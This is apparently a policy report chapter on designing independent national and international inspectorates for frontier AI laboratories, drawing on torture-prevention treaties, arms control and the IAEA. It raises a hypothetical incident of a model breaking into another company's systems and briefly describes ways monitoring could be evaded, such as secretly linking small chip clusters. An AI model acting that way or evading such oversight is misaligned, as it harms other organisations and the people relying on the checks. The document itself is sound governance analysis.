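Inspectors need to know that the government cannot stop their pay or dissolve their office if they report, for example, that a defence ministry kept a floor of a laboratory closed to them. Article 18 of OPCAT gives torture prevention inspectors some protection, but Brazil's president ended inspectors' salaries in 2019 and Kyrgyzstan's parliament abolished its inspection centre in 2025, even though both countries had ratified the treaty. An AI inspectorate could expect similar pressure, because governments buy from the laboratories and want them to stay ahead of foreign rivals.

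### What article 18 requires

Article 18 of the *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* requires a state to guarantee the functional independence of its national preventive mechanism (NPM) and the NPM's staff. The state must provide the necessary resources, ensure that the NPM's experts have the necessary skills and professional knowledge, and strive for gender balance and adequate representation of ethnic and minority groups. It must also give "due consideration" to the Paris Principles, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1993 as standards for national human rights institutions. The state funds these institutions, but they work independently of it. The Principles call for a broad human rights mandate, adequate funding and an open process for choosing members.

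Article 18 does not define functional independence. OHCHR's *Preventing Torture* (2018), a guide from the UN human rights office based on the Subcommittee's advice, divides it into legal, operational and financial parts. A constitution or statute should set out the body's powers, its members' terms and its source of funding. No minister, cabinet or president should control the body or give its staff instructions. The body should draft its own budget, present it and decide how to spend the money.

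OHCHR also warns that prosecutors, prison professionals, judges, defence lawyers and people close to the government may have a real or apparent conflict of interest, which would make them unsuitable as members. Some states favour five-year terms, while others prefer longer, non-renewable terms, which spare members from having to please whoever decides on reappointment.

An AI inspectorate would find it much harder than a national preventive mechanism (NPM) does to recruit staff who are both expert and independent. An NPM can recruit a doctor from an ordinary hospital to inspect prisons, but nearly everyone who has trained a frontier model has worked for a frontier laboratory.

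### Three forms of national body

OPCAT lets each state choose the form of its NPM. Most states have given the job to an existing human rights institution, according to the Association for the Prevention of Torture. Many of these are ombudsmen, officials who investigate the public's complaints against the authorities. Other states have created a new specialised body, and a few have designated a group of organisations.

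A new body has no other duties and can hire people suited to preventive work from the start. It also has to find offices, write its own rules and train its staff before its first visit. Recruitment alone can take years. According to OHCHR, Tunisia's parliament advertised for members of its new commission in November 2013, received too few applications, repeated the call several times and elected 16 members only in March 2016. A new AI inspectorate would be competing for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world.

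An existing institution can start sooner than a new one. It already has administrators, press officers and contacts in parliament, it often has a basis in the constitution, and its law may need only an amendment. Denmark's parliament, for example, amended the Ombudsman Act so that the ombudsman can enter private institutions where people may be detained. The ombudsman doesn't need a warrant and can get police help if necessary. An AI inspectorate would need much the same power to enter company premises.

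The main drawback is that such institutions are used to waiting for complaints. The Association for the Prevention of Torture warns that where one department handles both complaints and preventive visits, the complaints tend to displace the visits because they are "often both urgent and abundant". These institutions' staff are also almost all lawyers. The Subcommittee therefore advises giving the NPM's work to a separate unit with its own staff and budget, which removes much of the saving a government might have hoped for.

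The United Kingdom's National Preventive Mechanism is the best-known inspection body made up of a group of organisations. A small secretariat, a chair and a steering group coordinate its 21 members. According to the Mechanism, volunteers visit often and get to know a place in depth, while professional inspectorates periodically inspect many places. This arrangement let the government use existing expertise, and each organisation knows its own kind of institution.

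If a country divides inspections among a group of organisations, each must meet the treaty's standards of independence, and some may receive much more money for the work than others. Places can also fall outside every organisation's remit, as Britain's military detention facilities abroad did.

Few human rights institutions have anyone who can read a training log, so the case for using an existing one is weaker for AI than under OPCAT. A group of bodies could share the role, including the data protection authority, the cybersecurity agency and the government's testing centre. All three have useful staff, but the last two are usually part of the executive, and internal deployment might be nobody's responsibility. A new specialised body looks like the better choice, provided it has a legal right to borrow specialists from the others. It would take longer to set up and, as Kyrgyzstan's experience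 suggests, be easier to abolish.

### How governments weaken a national body

Governments can weaken inspectors without attacking them openly, for example by giving them too much other work. In May 2026, the Association for the Prevention of Torture wrote about what Colombia could learn from its neighbours as it sets up an NPM. It reported that Latin American mechanisms often come under pressure to investigate individual cases, especially where other state bodies fail to respond. An AI inspectorate would face the same pressure after every well-publicised incident. If a model broke into another company's systems, ministers and journalists would want the inspectors to find out who was to blame, and the inspectors would have to postpone routine visits.

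Money is another weak point. The association found that budgets, insurance and staffing rules for night visits often matter as much as the legal design. For example, inspectors with the legal right to enter any prison at night will not do so if nobody can authorise their overtime.

Governments can also influence who gets appointed. In 2012 Senegal's ministers approved a national observer of places of detention who had been a magistrate and justice ministry adviser, according to OHCHR. A detainee could reasonably wonder whether the observer favoured the ministry, though this background does not prove it. OHCHR suggests leaving selection to a special appointments body, a parliamentary committee or an independent judicial commission, after a public advertisement and consultation with civil society.

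Brazil created its torture prevention mechanism by statute in 2013. The mechanism began work in 2015 within the presidency's human rights secretariat, so its experts relied on the government they were inspecting for offices, staff and travel.

On 10 June 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro issued a decree that ended the experts' pay and, according to Human Rights Watch (2019), dismissed the serving members. It also barred volunteers with links to the campaign groups and academic institutions that sat on the national anti-torture committee, which excluded many of the people most likely to serve unpaid.

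The mechanism asked the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture for a legal opinion. The Subcommittee's *Views of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture* (2019) describes how the human rights ministry planned to support the 11 experts in future. The experts would have to hand back their passes and official phones, ask in advance for permission to enter the building or use an office, and depend on ministry staff for travel. The ministry would move their support staff to other units.

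The Subcommittee found the decree incompatible with OPCAT. It thought a few unpaid, part-time people could not plausibly cover the prisons of a country the size of Brazil. It also pointed out that experts who need a ministry's approval to travel must reveal their destination, so they can no longer make unannounced visits. The authorities had already refused to pay for a trip to the state of Ceará.

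In August 2019 a Brazilian federal court suspended the decree and ordered the ministry to reinstate the experts with pay. The government challenged the order and lost, but later that month the mechanism told the UN that the government was not complying. The dispute lasted until 2022, when the Supreme Court unanimously ruled the decree unconstitutional. According to the Association for the Prevention of Torture, which had campaigned for the ruling, the court held that the president had exceeded his powers because under the 2013 statute the experts were meant to be full-time and paid. The court also held that Brazil's treaty commitments required the state to provide the mechanism with money, administration and logistics as well as establish it.

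The mechanism has survived, and in April 2026 the national committee advertised for new experts (Comitê Nacional de Prevenção e Combate à Tortura, *Extrato do Edital de Seleção nº 1/2026*, 2026). But for nearly three years after the decree, the mechanism's experts could not be sure of their positions, and a government that wanted fewer prison visits would have gained something from the decree even though it lost in court.

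Kyrgyzstan's specialised inspection body, the National Center for the Prevention of Torture, has ceased operations. It opened after a 2012 law and, by its own count, made more than 17,000 visits in 13 years, as 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan’s National Center for Torture Prevention ceases operations* reported. In March 2025 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called it a "model for the Central Asia region".

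Three months later parliament voted to transfer its work to the ombudsman. Members passed the bill through its second and third readings in a single day, with substantial changes from the version they had approved at first reading, according to Human Rights Watch's *Kyrgyzstan* (2025). The Subcommittee was visiting the country at the time, and the next day Elina Šteinerte called the decision "a major step back in the fight against torture", according to the United Nations in Kyrgyzstan's *Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture concluded its official visit to Kyrgyzstan*. President Sadyr Japarov signed the bill in September, and the centre closed after the law took effect on 3 October.

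Kabar's *President Zhaparov meets Ombudsperson Jamanbaeva* (2025) reported that the government's stated reason was to eliminate duplication and strengthen human rights protection. This is plausible on its face, since an ombudsman is a common form of NPM, but Türk objected that Kyrgyzstan's ombudsman is not fully independent. There were also earlier signs of trouble. In 2020 Kyrgyzstan repealed a criminal penalty for obstructing the centre, and in 2022 the UN human rights office urged the government to drop a previous merger plan.

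The two outcomes differed largely because different branches of government attacked the inspection bodies. Brazil's president acted by decree and couldn't change the statute, so judges could hold him to it. Kyrgyzstan's parliament replaced the statute itself, which left the centre little to rely on in domestic law.

An AI inspectorate would need a statute that fixes its members' pay, its staff and the way it gets its budget, so that a minister cannot cut its resources by administrative order. Protecting it from a hostile legislature is harder. A treaty could require a state to notify the international inspectorate and wait, say, a year before changing the national body's powers, though this would only delay a determined parliament.

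### How independent is CAISSI?

If the United States wanted a national inspectorate, the government's testing centre, CAISI, would be an obvious candidate because it already evaluates frontier models. But it was not designed to meet article 18, and recent reports suggest how much it would have to change to do so.

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage CAISSI. An unnamed White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department made it necessary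 to bring the centre's leadership closer to White House decisions on AI.

The Associated Press followed on 8 November with a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

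The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI. Its statement mentioned the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers, but it neither confirmed nor denied the arrangement. Neither news story gives an example of anyone changing a test result.

Some of the centre's problems are known without relying on anonymous sources. Its last permanent director resigned after a few months and has not been permanently replaced. The director before that lost the job within days of starting. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

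By OHCHR's standards, CAISSI would lack operational independence even if its staff reported only to the Commerce Department, because the department is also part of the executive. The lack of a director with a fixed term and a legal duty to publish matters more than the move to the White House. Governments need experts who answer to them, especially on national security, and CAISSI can fill that role well without being independent. It would be better suited to lending specialists to an inspectorate than to acting as the inspectorate.

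### Inspectors, auditors and resident evaluators

A government could also rely on private auditors, or station evaluators permanently inside the companies.

Under the White House accord, six companies are to hire auditors, who will have a reason to avoid upsetting a client before the contract comes up for renewal. An NPM whose members owed their jobs to prison governors could not satisfy article 18, however honest they were. The accord's test also compares a system's behaviour with its designers' intentions without assessing whether those intentions were safe.

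The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a policy memo by Nicholas P. Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a way to make auditors independent of the companies they audit. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this with financial auditing in the United States, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the firms that check public companies' books.

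They chose private firms partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to remain independent and expert. If they are right, fixed terms might protect an American inspector less than OHCHR assumes. But the clearinghouse that assigns the auditors would also be federal, so a president who could put pressure on an inspectorate could put pressure on it too. The damage would probably be smaller, since officials would find it harder to rewrite an outside firm's report than one by their own staff. The voluntary fee is a more serious weakness, because the laboratory with the most to hide has the least reason to opt in. Congress would have to make participation compulsory.

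The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who works there every day can notice that a safety team has stopped attending launch meetings, which a visitor might never learn. The UK gets the same advantage from its volunteers' frequent visits.

Resident evaluators might also come to see things as their hosts do, and they would depend on the company for a desk, a pass and access to its computers. Brazil's ministry used this kind of dependence against its experts. The law would need to entitle residents to these things, and their employer would have to rotate them before friendships made it awkward to write a critical report.

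These arrangements could be combined under a public inspectorate, which would hold the right of entry and decide what to examine. It could have accredited firms run technical tests that it lacked the staff for, and place its own resident inspectors in the largest laboratories. A different team should lead the formal visits, so that nobody has to judge whether a resident colleague has missed something.

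### Conflicts of interest and pay

If an AI inspectorate applied OHCHR's advice on conflicts of interest literally, it would reject most of the people who understand the laboratories' work. An engineer who has left a laboratory may still own its shares or hope to go back. Evaluators who have never worked for a laboratory may depend on one for early access to models or take grants from a donor who has invested in a competitor.

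Disputes about such ties are hard to settle because people object to different ones. Someone who thinks the industry exaggerates AI's dangers may distrust an evaluator whose donors worry about catastrophe, while someone who fears those dangers may be more troubled by an evaluator full of former laboratory staff. Neither suspicion shows that a particular finding is wrong, but if inspectors publish nothing about their interests, critics can easily focus on that instead of the evidence.

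OPCAT practice offers a partial solution, since OHCHR expects members to have the necessary expertise collectively. An AI inspectorate could hire some former laboratory staff, require them to sell their shares, and keep them off visits to a former employer for several years. Lawyers, security specialists and investigators from aviation or medicine could fill many of the other posts. Inspectors would also have to wait before taking a job at a laboratory they had visited, because a company could otherwise reward a mild report with a job without breaking any rule.

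A long waiting period makes the job less attractive, so the inspectorate would have to pay more. Thirty inspectors would cost $3 million a year at salaries of $100,000 each, and $15 million at $500,000. CAISSI's entire budget would pay for only 20 inspectors at the higher salary, with nothing left for offices, travel or computing. If only 10 of the 30 needed the higher salary, the total would fall to $7 million.

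Even $15 million a year is a small sum for the companies involved. Split equally among the accord's six signatories, it would cost each of them $2.5 million. Keeping the inspectors independent of their funders is harder than raising the money. Companies that pay voluntarily can stop paying, while funding from general taxation would require the inspectorate to ask for money every year from politicians who may have disliked its last report.

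A compulsory levy would partly avoid both problems. A statute would set the formula, the tax authority would collect the money, and the inspectorate would receive it for several years at a time, so no company could lower its bill by complaining about a visit. OHCHR allows NPMs to accept private donations on top of their public funding, but an AI inspectorate should refuse donations from laboratories and their major investors.

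### A checklist for judging independence

These questions turn article 18 and the experience of Brazil, Kyrgyzstan and CAISSI into tests for a proposed AI inspectorate.

1. Does a constitution or statute set out the body's powers, staff and funding, and how quickly could a government change it?
2. Does someone outside the executive choose the members, and does the law list the only grounds for removing them?
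3. Can members afford to do the job full-time, on salaries that a minister cannot stop?
4. Can inspectors travel, enter a building and store their notes without asking a ministry or a laboratory for help?
5. Could a laboratory choose, pay or replace the people who inspect it?
6. Do inspectors declare their shares, funders and former employers, and wait before they work for a laboratory?
7. Does a separate team handle complaints and incidents, so that planned visits still happen in a bad month?
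8. If the body stopped reporting on its work, would anyone have a legal right to find out why?

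## Setting up the international body and dividing the work

Kyrgyzstan's parliament voted to abolish the national torture prevention centre, but it had no power over the Subcommittee, which publicly criticised the decision. An AI treaty would need an international inspectorate because no single government could close it or stop its inspectors' pay. The Subcommittee's major weakness is that it makes very few visits. In 2025 it planned eight but made four because the UN was short of money.

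### How states choose the members

States that belong to OPCAT nominate candidates, usually their own nationals, and elect the Subcommittee's 25 members by secret ballot. Members serve four years and can serve a second term if a state renominates them. The treaty requires states to consider geographical spread, legal traditions, gender balance and professional experience, according to GQUAL Campaign's *What's at Stake in the 2026 SPT Elections* (2026), an appeal from a group that promotes gender parity on international bodies. States fill about half the seats every two years, so some members always have experience. In 2024, for example, states elected 12 members and 13 stayed on, according to the United Nations' *Election of 12 members of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture*.

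Under rules of procedure published by Atlas of Torture, new members solemnly declare that they will act "impartially, independently and efficiently". Governments still have some influence over who fills the seats. If a member leaves early and the other states reject the proposed replacement, the government that nominated the departing member may propose someone else.

In mid-July, the 2026 election had only six nominees for 13 seats, four of them sitting members seeking a second term. By the vote on 1 October there were 22 candidates from 21 countries, and states filled every seat in the first round, according to BlackSeaNews' *Україна вперше в історії отримала місце у підкомітеті ООН із запобігання катуванням*, which quoted Ukraine's ambassador to the UN. Ukraine won its first seat with 60 votes. Lebanon's candidate received 76 of 96 votes, according to Libnanews' *Sanaa Hamza élue avec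 76 voix sur 96* (2026).

Something similar happened in 2024, when only 11 candidates had come forward for 12 seats by the August deadline, according to a United Nations note (2024). Governments seem to nominate late more often than they refuse, which leaves little time to examine the candidates. The results can also be lopsided. Six of the 13 winners in 2026 came from eastern Europe, which has between a fifth and a quarter of OPCAT's member states.

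An AI inspectorate that chose its members this way might gain capable lawyers and diplomats but few people who can read a training log. States could instead elect a small board after an independent panel publishes its assessment of each candidate's skills and financial interests. The board would hire full-time inspectors on merit. Inspectors should probably not visit laboratories in their own country, though this rule would make visits harder to staff, because many qualified people are citizens of the United States or China, where many of the laboratories are.

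### Contact, advice and training

The UN's *Eighteenth annual report of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture* (2025) describes how the Subcommittee kept in direct contact with NPMs in 2024. Its members form regional teams for Africa, the Americas, Europe, and Asia and the Pacific, and each team holds an annual online meeting with the NPMs in its region. In 2024 the meetings for the Americas and Europe were about independence. NPMs from the Americas said that a lack of resources had held them back and that greater autonomy had made their work more effective.

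Individual members also act as rapporteurs for particular countries, which gives each NPM someone to contact between meetings. Before visiting a country that has an NPM, the Subcommittee asks the NPM to evaluate itself. It can also send the NPM a report separate from the one it sends the government. It does not ask for these reports to be made public, so that NPMs can speak freely, but it requires a reply.

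This private channel would be worth copying for AI. A national inspectorate might need to admit that nobody on its staff understands a new testing method, or report that a minister has asked it to soften a finding. It probably wouldn't put either in a letter the minister could read.

OPCAT has very little money for training. A Special Fund, which relies on voluntary donations, supports NPMs and helps states carry out the Subcommittee's recommendations. In 2024 it awarded $316,545 to 11 projects in 10 states, or about $29,000 per project. Some grants were to help Gabon and Liberia set up NPMs that were already overdue, and others paid for training for judges, prison staff and police. The annual report lists only three donors, Germany, Denmark and Czechia. In 2025 the fund awarded slightly more than $400,000 to 16 projects.

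A grant of $29,000 would not pay for much of an AI specialist's time, so the international inspectorate would do better to share people and tools. National inspectors could join its visits to other countries, and it could maintain a shared library of tests that no single country could afford to develop. The British and American AI safety institutes agreed in 2024 to explore a similar exchange of staff and to carry out at least one joint test.

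### What each layer supplies

National inspectors can visit far more often than the Subcommittee. Kyrgyzstan's centre, in a country of some seven million people, averaged about 1,300 visits a year by its own count, while the whole Subcommittee visited just over 170 places of detention in 2024. National inspectors also speak the language, know the law and can return a month later to see whether a governor has kept a promise. The Subcommittee acknowledges that NPMs offer "unparalleled insights into domestic realities". When its own visits fell in 2025, its chair, María Luisa Romero, pointed out that NPMs were still inspecting, according to Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Announces 2026 Visit Plan As Liquidity Challenges Persist* (2025).

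The international body is useful mainly because the government it inspects does not control it, so it can say publicly that the national body is too weak. After visiting Honduras in 2024, the Subcommittee called for the NPM to have a stronger legal position and more money. After visiting Greece, it called on the government to ensure that the NPM could play an effective role. An NPM that made the same complaint could look self-interested and might annoy the people who set its budget. The Subcommittee can also compare countries, which a national body can rarely do.

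Neither layer can fully replace the other. At the end of 2024, the Subcommittee listed 15 of OPCAT's 94 member states as overdue in setting up an NPM, some by more than a decade. Detainees in those countries have only the Subcommittee's occasional visits. The Subcommittee's protest also did not save the Kyrgyz centre.

For AI, the national inspectorate could do most of the inspecting. It would keep the register of covered models, visit each laboratory several times a year, interview staff, handle classified sites and check whether the company had acted on earlier advice. The international inspectorate would visit less often and spend much of its time examining the national inspectorate's work.

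International inspectors could check a national team's work by repeating a sample of it. They could choose one of the previous year's visits, read the national team's notes, then go to the same laboratory and repeat a few of the interviews and tests. If the national team had reported that only 40 people could copy a model's weights and the international team found 400, either the laboratory had changed or the first team had missed something. A repeat visit would take much less time than a full inspection, and national inspectors would know that somebody might check any of their reports.

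The international body would also be best placed to examine a company that works in several countries. The inspectorate in the country where the company has its headquarters might find careful rules about who can use a model, while another country's inspectorate finds that nobody follows them at a rented data centre. An international team could visit both sites in the same fortnight.

The international body would also need to coordinate with regional bodies. Otherwise, an AI laboratory in Europe could receive the same questions from a national inspectorate, the EU's AI Office and the international body, and could reasonably complain. The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture and the older European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) have exchanged letters about avoiding duplication, and in 2024 they discussed naming a contact person in each other's secretariats.

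### A visit every 12 years, or every 24

The Subcommittee made eight visits in 2024, each lasting seven to 12 days. Its members interviewed more than 3,800 people, mostly detainees, in places that included 58 prisons, 69 police stations and one military facility. The members serve part-time, and they also spent four weeks that year in meetings in Geneva.

In 2025 the Subcommittee visited only Serbia, Peru, New Zealand and Mozambique, according to UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report*. It went to more than 100 places and interviewed more than 900 people. It moved its visits to Burundi, France and Mexico to 2026, for which it planned six visits in all. Afghanistan was also on the 2025 programme but was not in the 2026 plan.

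OPCAT had 96 member states by November 2025. On average, the Subcommittee would reach each of them once every 12 years at eight visits a year, every 16 years at the six visits planned for 2026, and every 24 years at four visits a year, though it can visit some countries more often than others. Members can serve no more than eight consecutive years, so even at the 2024 rate a typical country would never see the same member twice. The Subcommittee says it needs to make at least 12 visits a year, but 12 would still leave an average of eight years between visits to each country.

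The cause is financial. Article 25 of OPCAT makes the UN responsible for the Subcommittee's expenses, so its visits depend on UN members paying their dues, including members that never joined OPCAT. The shortage also affected its parent body, the Committee against Torture. UN Geneva's *le comite contre la torture ouvre les travaux de sa 84e session* (2026) reported that the Committee lost meeting time in July and November 2025 and postponed six country reviews. In April 2026 the Subcommittee's chair could not even attend the Geneva meeting where its annual report was due, so the vice-chair, Elina Šteinerte, presented it. She said the Subcommittee had saved enough to pay for the postponed visit to Mexico.

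The CPT made 22 visits to 20 countries in 2025, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Council of Europe's Committee for the prevention of torture (CPT)*. The Council of Europe has 46 member states, so each can expect a visit about every two years. The gap between the two bodies is smaller when measured in places inspected. The CPT saw 182 places in 2025, about eight per visit, while the Subcommittee saw about 21 per visit in 2024. The CPT's shorter, more frequent visits look better for prevention, because a government that expects inspectors back in about two years has more reason to act on what they said last time.

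An AI treaty should therefore fund inspections from outside the UN's general budget. Member states could pay the international inspectorate directly, several years in advance, and let it build a reserve large enough for a full year of visits. States that host laboratories could give the inspectorate part of the levy they collect from companies.

### The same calculation for AI laboratories

Far fewer places develop frontier AI than hold prisoners. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge estimates that international governance could concentrate on five to 10 companies. Belfield argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that hardly anyone can afford the scarce chips and electricity needed for frontier training.

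To show the scale, suppose there are 10 such companies with headquarters in six states. The table gives the average time between visits at four rates.

| Visits a year | Each of 96 OPCAT states | Each of 6 AI host states | Each of 10 AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Subcommittee in 2025) | 24 years | 18 months | 30 months |
| 8 (Subcommittee in 2024) | 12 years | 9 months | 15 months |
| 12 (the Subcommittee's stated minimum) | 8 years | 6 months | 10 months |
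| 22 (CPT in 2025) | 4.4 years | about 3 months | 5.5 months |

Even at the pace of the Subcommittee's worst recent year, inspectors could visit every AI company in two and a half years. That is still too slow, because AI capabilities evolve on cycles of six to 24 months, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate. A company could replace both its main model and the team that built it between visits. Eight visits a year would be a reasonable minimum, and 22 would let inspectors see most new models while they were still in use.

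The figures depend heavily on which states count as hosts. If the treaty also covered states that merely rent out data centres, there might be 20 hosts, and eight visits a year would reach each one only every 30 months. The international inspectorate could leave most of those sites to national inspectors and visit a data centre when it had a particular reason, such as two conflicting national reports.

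Each visit would need people who are much harder to find. If a team of six spent two weeks at a laboratory and four more preparing and writing the report, eight visits would take 288 inspector-weeks (8 × 6 × 6). At 45 working weeks a year, that is work for about seven people, and 22 visits would need about 18. Any government could pay for a staff that size. But several of the 18 would have to understand how laboratories train and test models, hold security clearances that more than one government accepts, and own no shares in any of the companies. Frontier laboratories also pay senior engineers several times what nuclear and chemical inspectors earn.

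Keeping these people could be as difficult as hiring them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) limits its inspectors to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that it is already losing expertise as a result. Term limits make sense for an elected board, whose members might otherwise try to please the governments that re-elect them. There is less reason to apply them to technical staff, who could stay as long as they kept their skills up to date and did not visit the same laboratory too often.

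### Nuclear, chemical and aviation models

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. That is more than two per facility, far more than the Subcommittee could manage. The IAEA also leaves cameras and seals behind to record what happens between visits. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has around 100 international civil servants enforcing its treaty, and long experience with private industry. Both have permanent professional staff, which would suit AI inspection better than the Subcommittee's part-time experts.

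Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would set safety standards, check that companies met them and help spread the benefits of AI, just as the IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear energy while guarding against weapons. Belfield expects it to grow in stages. Government institutes would test models and agree on common methods, summits would turn these into standards, and monitors would start by checking whether companies had published what they promised. Trial inspections of data centres would come last. The IAEA's safeguards also began narrowly, covering only research reactors and small power reactors.

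Critics of this analogy say that governments do not agree about the dangers of frontier AI the way they did about nuclear weapons, and that software is too intangible to inspect. Belfield replies that government testing will supply evidence of the dangers, and that training a frontier model requires enormous, visible equipment. The point about equipment is convincing for training but less so for a finished model, which a thief can copy onto ordinary storage. Belfield also concedes that the plan becomes much less attractive if developers learn to spread training across many sites, which Scher and Thiergart say is increasingly possible.

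When Belfield wrote in September 2024, the American AI Safety Institute looked like a founding member of an international network. The US government has since renamed the institute, and its duties now include opposing foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome.

The International Civil Aviation Organization is a cheaper model. It audits governments instead of inspecting every airline, checking whether each government has the laws, staff and procedures to supervise its own airlines. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an AI organisation of this kind in 2023. According to Belfield, it would certify jurisdictions, whereas an agency like the IAEA would monitor companies and their data centres.

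Auditing regulators has two advantages for AI. There would be only six regulators to audit under the assumption above, and the auditors would rarely need to go near model weights. But a national regulator can have excellent procedures and still miss, or choose to ignore, what is happening in a laboratory, and an auditor who sees only the regulator's files may not find out.

OPCAT combines the two approaches. The Subcommittee advises the national body and can also visit prisons itself to check the national body's account. An international AI inspectorate could use aviation-style audits for most of its work and keep a right to enter any laboratory. It would not have to use that right often, but without it, it would have to rely on the national inspectorates to assess their own work.

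The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, relies more on governments. Article 26 requires each party to have an independent and impartial body to oversee compliance, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. OPCAT sets similar requirements for an NPM, but the convention has no equivalent of the Subcommittee to check whether the national body works.

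It would also miss most of what happens in a frontier laboratory. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) concludes that exemptions for most private-sector activity and for national security will probably limit the convention's effectiveness. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, pressed for flexibility in how the convention treats companies. European negotiators could accept this because the EU's AI Act already bound companies in their countries, and they wanted as many states as possible to sign.

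The convention's strength is its potential reach, since countries outside Europe can join. Negotiators might add an inspection protocol to it, as states added OPCAT to the main convention against torture. The protocol would have to apply to private companies even where the convention does not, and governments that fought to exempt companies from the convention would presumably do the same with the protocol.

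### What 33 arms control treaties suggest

Andersson Sundén and colleagues' study of arms control distinguishes three sources of inspectors: the states themselves, who inspect each other, a new organisation created by the treaty, or an existing organisation that lends its inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States kept 30 inspectors next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, where they watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

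In the treaties studied, international organisations use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban, for example, has a network of 337 facilities around the world. This network is the main precedent for the proposed Global AI Monitoring Network.

They also looked at treaty clauses about states' own means of surveillance, such as satellites and intercepted signals. All 10 clauses that forbid interference with this surveillance, and all seven that forbid concealment, are in treaties between two states. They suggest that an AI treaty among many states should also protect such surveillance, because governments will probably want to track chips and electricity for themselves.

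The findings deserve some caution because they came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and the database records what negotiators wrote into treaties, which may differ from what worked. The main result in favour of an international inspectorate is also weaker than it first appears, since slightly less than half of even the treaties among many states use inspectors from an institution.

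Continuous monitoring would fill a large gap in the OPCAT model, since visitors who come once a year cannot know how a laboratory used its chips in the other 50 weeks. Electricity data can suggest that a company has started a large training run, but it will not show that the company skipped a safety test beforehand or that the person who objected has since left. Part of the proposed network also depends on data that companies would send voluntarily, and a company with something to hide could stop sending it.

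### When a treaty needs verification instead

Preventive visits work only if the people being visited can gain something from being open. A prison governor may want help with overcrowding, and a laboratory's head of security may want a report that helps win a bigger budget. But a state that is secretly breaking a treaty wants inspectors to find nothing. If governments agree on a limit that one of them could benefit from breaking, the others will need proof of compliance, which confidential advice will not give them.

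Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty of this kind. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties. The ban would rule out training many existing models again. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.

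Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would pass 10²² operations in about 18 days but would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴. An illegal run would therefore need many more chips. Someone who secretly linked 50 of these small clusters could in principle reach 10²⁴ operations in about five weeks, so the coalition would also have to track individual chips from the factory onwards.

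Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and states could call for challenge inspections. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce a separate ban on certain kinds of research. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and that these checks could leak sensitive information.

OPCAT's confidential reports would be badly suited to enforcing this treaty. Neither China nor the United States would accept a confidential promise from the other to improve. A verification body would have to keep samples and records that both sides trusted, reach a formal finding on whether a state had complied, and send that finding to all the parties quickly enough for them to respond.

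As of December 2026, no treaty limits AI training, but preventive inspectors could start work without one. If governments later set a limit, they should create a separate body to enforce it.

OPCAT shows how carefully the two would have to be kept apart. The Subcommittee and the Committee against Torture belong to the same treaty system, but at their joint meeting in November 2024 they discussed how confidentiality limits their cooperation. The Subcommittee said it would continue to share public information with the Committee, such as which states had not replied to its reports.

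AI inspectors could follow a similar rule. The verification body could tell the preventive body where the chips are, to help it choose sites. The preventive body would not share notes from its private interviews with the verification body, because if it did, engineers would soon treat every preventive visit as an investigation.

The confidentiality rule would need an exception for inspectors who found a prohibited training run, since governments would not tolerate a body that knew about one and did not report it. The treaty should define the exception narrowly, and inspectors should explain it before each interview. Some engineers would then say less, and those who knew about a prohibited run would have the most reason to keep quiet.

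## Carrying out a visit to an AI laboratory

The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture made eight visits in 2024, each of which covered about 21 places of detention and 475 people on average. It lists more than 1,400 interviews, some of them with groups, and visit dates that add up to 76 days. Its teams therefore averaged about two places and 18 interviews a day, even though they spent part of each visit travelling and meeting officials.

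A national AI inspectorate visiting a laboratory would see fewer buildings and people than inspectors see in a prison, but far more records. It could follow the same order as a prison visit but divide its time differently.

### The steps of a detention visit

The manual by APT and IIHR describes a Subcommittee visit from the choice of country through preparation and the mission to a possible return visit. National visits are shorter but involve much the same steps.

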